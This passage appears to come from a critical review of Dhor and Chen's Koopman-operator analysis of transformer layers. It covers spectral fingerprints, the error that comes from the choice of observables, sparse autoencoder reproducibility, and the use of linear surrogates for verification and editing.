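The modes clearly carry relevant information, but the principal components, which require no dynamics, carry more. The modes also aligned poorly with the known heads. Even 96 of the 128 modes reached an alignment of only 0.26 with the heads that copy the right name, compared with 0.125 for random directions and a target of 0.8. When Dhor and Chen repeated the selection on new samples, the subspaces spanned by the 16 most relevant modes had a median agreement of only 0.29. So although the spectrum was reproducible, the samples affected which modes would make up an explanation.

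This experiment measures how much the removed directions matter, but it doesn't test whether the fitted operator predicts the effect of removing them. An operator could correctly predict a small effect, or identify an important direction but mispredict the effect of removing it.

Dhor and Chen prove that modes and principal components can't coincide when the eigenvectors aren't perpendicular, and in all three models they are far from perpendicular. The theorem assumes random, uncorrelated control inputs and a matrix under which every state eventually decays to zero. It explains why the two sets of directions differ, but not why the principal components do better. A further experiment suggests that their advantage is local. Dhor and Chen predicted later states from a few directions at one layer and scored each choice of directions on a scale from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (random). The principal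 components' lead over the modes shrank from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead, though the modes never did better.

#### Two seeds of one architecture

If the spectrum is a fingerprint of a model, it can be used to tell models apart. Dhor and Chen proposed calling two models distinct when their spectra differ by more than the spectra from two fits to the same model. By this criterion, the models were distinct in all 36 comparisons between different model families. They were also distinct in all nine comparisons between copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed only in the random seed. The spectra of the closest pair of copies differed by 4.64 times the threshold.

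They regard this as a failure of the criterion and blame the observables, which they chose separately for each model. Choosing them separately adds a mismatch that more data doesn't remove. Alternatively, the copies may really have different spectra, since different seeds lead to different weights. In that case the criterion is right, but two models can do much the same job with different spectra. The distances retain some information, because copies of one model were usually closer to each other than models from different families.

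Dhor and Chen also tried to make sparse autoencoders more reproducible by adding a training penalty that pushes their features towards a closed set of observables. The difference between spectra from two halves of the data fell by 41%, but the average similarity between features from different seeds also fell, from 0.526 to 0.428. A more reproducible spectrum doesn't necessarily make the features that people interpret more reproducible.

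### Why a reproducible spectrum is not enough

The layer that swaps 1 and 2 has a perfectly reproducible linear fit. With enough samples, anyone will find a slope of 0.8 to as many decimal places as they like. Yet the layer never multiplies anything by 0.8, only by 2 or by 0.5. Adding $x^3$ as a second observable makes the description exact for these four inputs, because

$$g(x) = 2.5x - 0.5x^3,$$

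and the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are $1$ and $-1$. The value 0.8 is not among them. More data can't correct it, because the error comes from the choice of observables.

Dhor and Chen acknowledge this bias. Their theorem requires a closed set of observables, but their fits leave relative errors of 0.30 for GPT-2 small, 0.18 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.15 for Qwen3-8B-Base. It also requires control inputs and lifted states to be uncorrelated, but they found strong correlations in a few directions. The fit can still converge to a specific matrix at the same rate, but the eigenvalues of that matrix needn't be those of the true Koopman operator.

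They offer one check against an independent measurement. After they added the logarithm of the state's length as an observable, the largest eigenvalue was 1.137 in GPT-2 small, where the measured growth of the states is a factor of 1.111 per layer. The two figures are about as close in the other two models. However, growth by a constant factor adds a constant to the logarithm at each layer, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1, so the match may come from the principal components, which grow along with the state, rather than from the logarithm.

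Even exact eigenvalues do not specify which directions they belong to. Suppose one system preserves the first entry of the state and halves the second, while another does the reverse. Both have the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. If the output depends only on the first entry, a change to that entry persists in the first system and fades in the second. Dhor and Chen conclude that models with equal spectra are "indistinguishable under first-order interventions", but this can be true only if one may also relabel the directions. The eigenvectors would supply the missing information, but estimating them is what requires about $6 \times 10^{16}$ samples.

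They also derive how an intervention should spread through the layers. After $k$ layers, a change $\delta$ to the lifted state becomes $A^k\delta$, and its component along each mode grows or shrinks by that mode's factor $\lambda^k$. They haven't compared these predictions with measured effects, and call this the natural next experiment. The predictions will probably have errors because the formula uses the same matrix at every layer, although their own measurements show that adjacent layers differ. The formula also holds attention's contribution fixed, although that contribution depends on the token's own state.

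### Using an imperfect surrogate

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation will be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and must be wrong on some inputs. They suggest asking instead whether it is faithful enough to be useful, for a particular model and task or in a particular region of inputs. This is the best argument for linear surrogates, because an engineer who knows how large the error is, and where it occurs, can still use an imperfect surrogate.

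In verification, the error identity turns guarantees for single blocks into a guarantee for the whole network. Suppose every one-step error is at most 0.001 for all states that inputs in some region can produce, and the later operators never lengthen a vector. The final error after 36 blocks is then at most 0.036. If the surrogate gives one class a lead of more than 0.072 throughout the region, the network must choose that class too. The weak point is the bound of 0.001, which must hold for every reachable state. Dynamic mode decomposition does not provide such a bound, because it minimises an average error over recorded states, but other linear approximations do. For a ReLU with inputs between $-1$ and $1$, for example, the line $0.5x + 0.25$ is never off by more than 0.25.

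Dhor and Chen also derive an upper bound on the error from dropping modes. This bound applies to the difference between a small linear model and a larger one, so a guarantee about the transformer would also have to include the larger model's error.

A surrogate used for editing can be less faithful, because it only has to help the engineer find a promising change, as long as the engineer then makes the corresponding change to the real network's weights and measures the result. The class-removal experiment with Koopman autoencoders left out this step.

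The same applies to a search for important blocks. Removing each of 36 blocks in turn takes only 36 tests, but there are 7,140 ways to remove three at once. A surrogate could rank all of them with little compute, and the engineer could test the top 50 on the network itself. A wrong ranking would waste tests and might miss an important combination, but it wouldn't lead to a false claim about the combinations tested. Fitting the operators for this search would be worthwhile only if the ranking beat simpler ones, such as adding up how much each block changes the state.
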